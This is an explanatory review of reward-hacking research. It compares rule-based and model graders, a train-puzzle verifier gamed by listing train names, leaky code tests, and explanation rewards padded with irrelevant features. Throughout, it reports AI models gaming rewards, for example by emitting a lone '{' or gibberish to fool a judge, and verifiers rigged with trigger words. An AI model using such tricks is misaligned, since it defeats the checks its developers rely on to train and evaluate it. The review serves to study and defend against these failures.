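Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared strict and flexible graders on fixed sets of answers and then in training. They had GPT-4o label 8,000 answers to mathematics questions, after checking that its labels agreed closely with human annotators' labels.

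On a subset of one strong model's answers, three common rule-based verifiers had almost perfect precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) but lower recall (the share of correct answers they accept). For instance, the rules could fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". Recall was lower for stronger models, which solve harder questions whose answers are more complicated.

For the training experiments, Huang and colleagues built a hybrid grader. A rule checked each answer first, and a small language model rechecked only the answers the rule rejected. They also fine-tuned the small model for grading, which raised its average precision from 68 to 73 percent and its recall from 49 to 62 percent on the answers the rule had rejected.

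| Grader used in training | Best average score on six mathematics tests | Hacking observed |
|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 55.0 | No |
| Rule, then the original small model | 57.3 | No |
| Rule, then the fine-tuned small model | 55.6 | Yes, after about 450 steps |

The model being trained had scored 41.0 at the start. In the third run, it learned to earn rewards with a single symbol such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. The training reward rose sharply, while the reward GPT-4o assigned fell steeply. The score of 55.6 comes from the best point in the run, so it understates how badly the run ended.

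So the grader that did better on a fixed set of answers did worse in training. A fixed set contains answers a model gives when it is trying to solve the problem, and hardly any of those are a single bracket. Training changes the answers until they include whatever the grader wrongly accepts.

The original small model was also easy to fool. When Huang and colleagues gave it wrong answers designed to deceive it, it accepted about a fifth of the gibberish and about a quarter of the empty symbols. They suspect that the model in training was too weak to find these weaknesses. The second row of the table is therefore weak evidence that the hybrid grader would be safe with a stronger model.

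The same deceptive patterns rarely fooled one model grader, xVerify-3B-Ia. It gave only a verdict, while most model graders in the study wrote out their reasoning first, which gives a misleading answer more chance to steer them. When Huang and colleagues trained a model against xVerify-3B-Ia, the rewards it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

Flexible graders seem to help most where rule-based graders miss the most correct answers. On general science, where the rule recognised only 47 percent of correct answers, the hybrid grader's advantage grew from 2.3 to 3.6 points. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, studied answers that are especially hard to check by rule, such as matrices and piecewise functions. They collected 168 cases in which the rule-based checker math-verify disagreed with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and human labels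 showed that o3 was right in 94 percent of them. That figure covers only disagreements, so it leaves out every case in which both graders made the same mistake and doesn't measure o3's overall accuracy. Their best training results also came from using a strong model as the verifier.

### Listing the trains

A strict grading program can also be easy to exploit. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, tested models on puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, for example by colour and length, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a short logic program that states a general rule explaining the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

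Many different programs can express the same rule, so the usual verifier doesn't look at how an answer is written. It runs the program and checks whether every train gets the right label. A model can pass this check without finding any rule, by writing

```
eastbound(train0).
eastbound(train3).
eastbound(train7).
```

and so on for every eastbound train. Some answers disguised the list as a rule, for instance "a train is eastbound if it has car0_1, or car3_1, or car7_1", where each name belongs to one particular car.

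The verifier works as its author intended, so this is a misconceived objective, not a bug. The author wrongly assumed that a program that gives the right labels must contain a rule.

Helff and colleagues detected these lists by renaming the objects. If `train0` becomes `t1` and `car0` becomes `c1` while all the colours and lengths stay the same, a real rule still gives the right labels, but a list of the old names doesn't. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original check but failed the one with renamed objects.

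They gave each model 1,000 puzzles in four levels of difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini has settings for how much reasoning it does before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Shortcuts | Hardest puzzles solved with a real rule |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 8% |
| Medium | 32 | 23% |
| High | 84 | 44% |

(The counts by difficulty for the last row add up to 83.) More reasoning therefore produced both more real solutions and more shortcuts. The shortcuts were concentrated in the harder puzzles, where finding a rule takes more work.

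Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts among the models they classed as trained without verifiable rewards, though they had to presume how OpenAI had trained its models. Among those they classed as trained with verifiable rewards, the number of shortcuts varied widely. Olmo-3 32B, an open model, took none, while Olmo-3.1 32B, which had more of this training, took 13. GPT-5 took four, and the smaller GPT-5-nano took 368. These comparisons can't isolate the verifier's effect, since the models differ in many other ways.

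Helff and colleagues tested the cause more directly by training two copies of the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on the train puzzles for about 500 steps. One copy earned its reward from the original check and the other from the renamed check. The researchers scored both copies out of 10 with each check.

In the first run, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The score on the original check then kept climbing while the score on the renamed check levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points by the end. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. Both verifiers were deterministic programs that differed only in the renaming. This is good evidence that the loophole in the original check caused the shortcuts, although it comes from a single pair of runs with one fairly small model.

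### Would a ban on names have worked?

Both kinds of list depend on the names of particular trains or cars. A verifier could have rejected any answer that contained such a name. Helff and colleagues did not try this, so we can only infer whether it would have closed the loophole.

Banning object names from the rules would probably have worked as well as checking the rules on renamed objects. A rule without names can refer only to properties such as colour and length, and to which train has which kind of car. Renaming the objects changes none of these, so the rule would give every train the same label as before, and any rule that passed the original check would also pass the renamed one. The ban would also have to cover indirect ways of picking out an object, such as "the train whose name comes first in the alphabet".

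This supports the case for restriction, because a designer who thinks of renaming is already worried about lists. A designer who followed the rule of least power might have left names out of the language just because a general rule doesn't need them, and would have closed the loophole without having thought of it.

But the restriction here applies to the language of the answers. The reward function that enforces it can be an ordinary Python program, and a reward machine that defined "correct" by calling the original verifier would have kept the loophole.

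A ban on names would leave another loophole. A model could describe each eastbound train by its properties, as in "a train is eastbound if it has a short red car and a long blue one, or three green cars, or …", with one clause per train. This is still a list, but it contains no names, so renaming the trains would not expose it. A designer would have to limit the length of answers or test them on new trains to catch it.

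### Leaky tests that did little harm

Not every flaw in a grader leads to damage like that in the train puzzles. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) found a case in which closing loopholes hardly mattered.

The study used MBPP, a collection of short Python programming tasks. Each task comes with about three tests, and a wrong program can often pass them all. A related project provides about a hundred extra tests per task. Zhang trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, using the original tests to reward five of the copies and the extra tests to reward another five. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main questions and the criteria for answering them before collecting the data.

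The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. On new tasks scored with the extra tests, the models trained on those leaky tests did only 0.20 points worse. With 95 percent confidence, the gap was at most 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance.

The training tests did reward some wrong programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests and judged about 48 percent of them to be truly wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36 to 61 percent. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the extra tests. But the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake. Zhang concludes that training rewarded errors the model was already making but did not teach it to exploit the tests.

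Two other model families gave similar results, although no model had more than 1.5 billion parameters. Zhang also found that models trained on leaky tests ended 1.6 points behind on the held-out tasks whose own tests were leaky. This hints at harm, but the analysis was exploratory and did not replicate cleanly.

The two studies fit the rival accounts of reward hacking that *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes. One account is that a model inherits its hacks from before this stage of training, and the other is that training amplifies them. A model uses the same parameters for every question, so what it learns from one question can affect its answers to others. The paper reports that this sharing can both suppress and amplify hacking.

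The train puzzles and the programming tasks may have come out differently partly because of how many tasks a single trick works on. Listing the trains works on every puzzle, so rewarding it on one puzzle encourages the model to use it on others. A wrong program that passes three weak tests usually works on only one task. In the task where wrong programs passed most persistently, all 55 truly wrong programs were different. This explanation is a conjecture, because the two studies also differ in their models and in the length and difficulty of their tasks.

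### Hiding distinctions from the reward

One recent experiment comes closer to a restricted language, because it varied what the reward could distinguish while also measuring the true reward exactly. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, used programs that decide whether to allow or block an action by an AI agent. Each decision depends on up to ten features, such as the agent's role and the tool it wants to use. A language model had to explain a decision by citing the features that mattered. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of features, so a computer can work out exactly which features mattered.

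The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against the exact reward and against degraded versions of it. The model started with a true score of 0.73. Before training, they measured how often each reward gave the worse of two explanations a higher score, counting a tie as half.

| What the reward checked | Worse explanation preferred | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
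| All the features that mattered, and no others | 0% | 0.84 and 0.91 |
| The same, but treating three related features as one | 3% | 0.84 and 0.81 |
| Only the decision, "allow" or "block" | 50% | 0.71 |
| Whether the cited features were enough to fix the decision | 21% | 0.67 and 0.64 |
| Whether the features that mattered were among those cited | 13% | 0.69 |

Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs. Only the second and third rows resemble a restriction on what a reward function can express. Merging three features into one is like giving a reward machine one event when its designer wanted three. The merging did little harm because the merged reward still ranked most explanations correctly, though the weaker of the two runs lost slightly more than the researchers had predicted.

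Rewarding only the decision was a much coarser restriction. The model almost always stated the right decision, so every explanation in a group earned the same reward, and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. It showed no sign of exploiting the reward.

The model did exploit the last two rewards. Neither penalised irrelevant features, so the model cited more and more of them. In one late example, it cited eight when only three mattered. A designer could have added that penalty in any language that could count features, so of the two distances, the flaw belongs to designer's error. It did more damage than either restriction.

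The size of the drop in the true score is uncertain. Rewarding explanations merely for citing enough features originally lowered the score by 0.22 relative to the exact reward, but by only 0.02 to 0.10 in ten further runs with other settings. The tasks were also unusual in having an exact definition of a good explanation.

The researchers also tried a language model as the judge. It did no measurable harm, since the true score ended at 0.87, the same as the average for the exact reward. But this was a single run, and the judge had ranked explanations fairly accurately in an audit on the training tasks.

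### What decides whether an error matters

Gupta and Joshi's survey helps explain these mixed results. It found that the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what the checker tests and who built it than on what type of checker it is.

| Checker | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that compares final answers | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model judging the same set of problems | 33.6% | 16.2% |
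| AceMath-7B-RM, a neural reward model for mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% |

The last row, from a different study that used artificially corrupted answers, shows that a neural grader can be stricter than a rule. Programs used as graders also vary in strictness. MBPP's original tests mostly err by accepting wrong code, but in another study, where a language model wrote the tests for code repairs, 62 percent of the tests were defective and rejected a repair known to be correct.

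Suppose that a verifier accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones. A correct answer then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$, so the difference between them is

$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

If the errors are random, theory predicts that $J$ sets the speed of learning. The model learns nothing when $J$ is zero and learns to give wrong answers when $J$ is negative. A rule whose only mistake is rejecting 14 percent of correct answers has a $J$ of 0.86, and so does a judge whose only mistake is accepting 14 percent of wrong answers. In an experiment with programming tasks, though, false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same $J$. When $J$ was 0.3, the model scored 14.6 with mostly false positives and 16.0 with mostly false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

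Some models can tolerate a lot of random grading error. In one study, a model from Alibaba's Qwen family scored 72 percent on a mathematics test after training with a verifier that gave the wrong verdict on 40 percent of the questions, compared with 76 percent after training with correct verdicts. A Llama model in the same study collapsed when the verifier was wrong on 30 percent.

Errors that a model can trigger at will are far more dangerous. In arithmetic experiments described in the survey, Egashira and colleagues planted such errors in a verifier. When the word "python" triggered a false positive, accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a sound verifier. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this damage, because using it earned too little reward.

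This explains most of the results above. Any model can type a bracket or list the trains once it discovers that doing so earns reward. When a rule-based checker fails to recognise "180 minutes", the model loses reward, so it can't exploit the error. Gupta and Joshi therefore consider DeepSeek's choice of rules sound. They add that replacing a rule with a model grader is dangerous only if the model in training can trigger the grader's false positives.

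Separate audits of correctness can limit the damage. When Moya and colleagues trained a language model, its reward rose while its answers became less correct. A correction based on such audits reversed the decline in correctness.

The evidence behind the survey is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Most tasks were mathematical, few models had more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results rest on a single run. Gupta and Joshi compare only the directions of effects across studies, because the studies differ too much to compare effect sizes.

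The reliance on Qwen matters because some Qwen models improve under almost any reward, which can make a flawed grader look harmless. Random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. The Qwen model may have improved because it had already seen the test. Given the first 60 percent of a problem, it could reproduce the rest for more than half of the problems, while a Llama model did so for about 4 percent.

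### What the three views can claim

The rule-based checkers in mathematics offer some support for restriction, since they almost never accepted a wrong answer and the model did not hack them. The possible ban on names offers some too. But the original verifier for the train puzzles was also a strict, deterministic program, and the model exploited it. The mathematics checkers were protected because a wrong answer rarely matches the right one, which depends on the task as much as on the grader. Helff and colleagues closed their loophole with an extra check, much as fuzzing closes one by supplying cases that the author overlooked.

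Those who expect restriction to hurt can cite the 2.3 and 3.6 points lost when training with rules. But that loss only shows that the model learned less, and they predict something worse, a crude stand-in that the model exploits. The train puzzles are a better example, because checking the labels is a crude stand-in for checking whether the model found a rule. Still, the developers could have written the better check. A designer would have been stuck with the crude one only if the reward language had no way to rename the trains or inspect the answer.

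Models have exploited many kinds of graders, including fine-tuned judges, logic checkers and hand-written formulas, which gives some support to the view that language makes no difference. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly treats training from human feedback, AI feedback and verifiable rewards as sharing one weakness. Like the theorem about hackable proxies, this evidence supports only the weak version of the view. With the same model and puzzles, renaming the objects reduced a gap of 3.5 points to almost nothing. A defender of the view can reply that the renamed check was a better objective, not a different language, and these experiments cannot rule that out.
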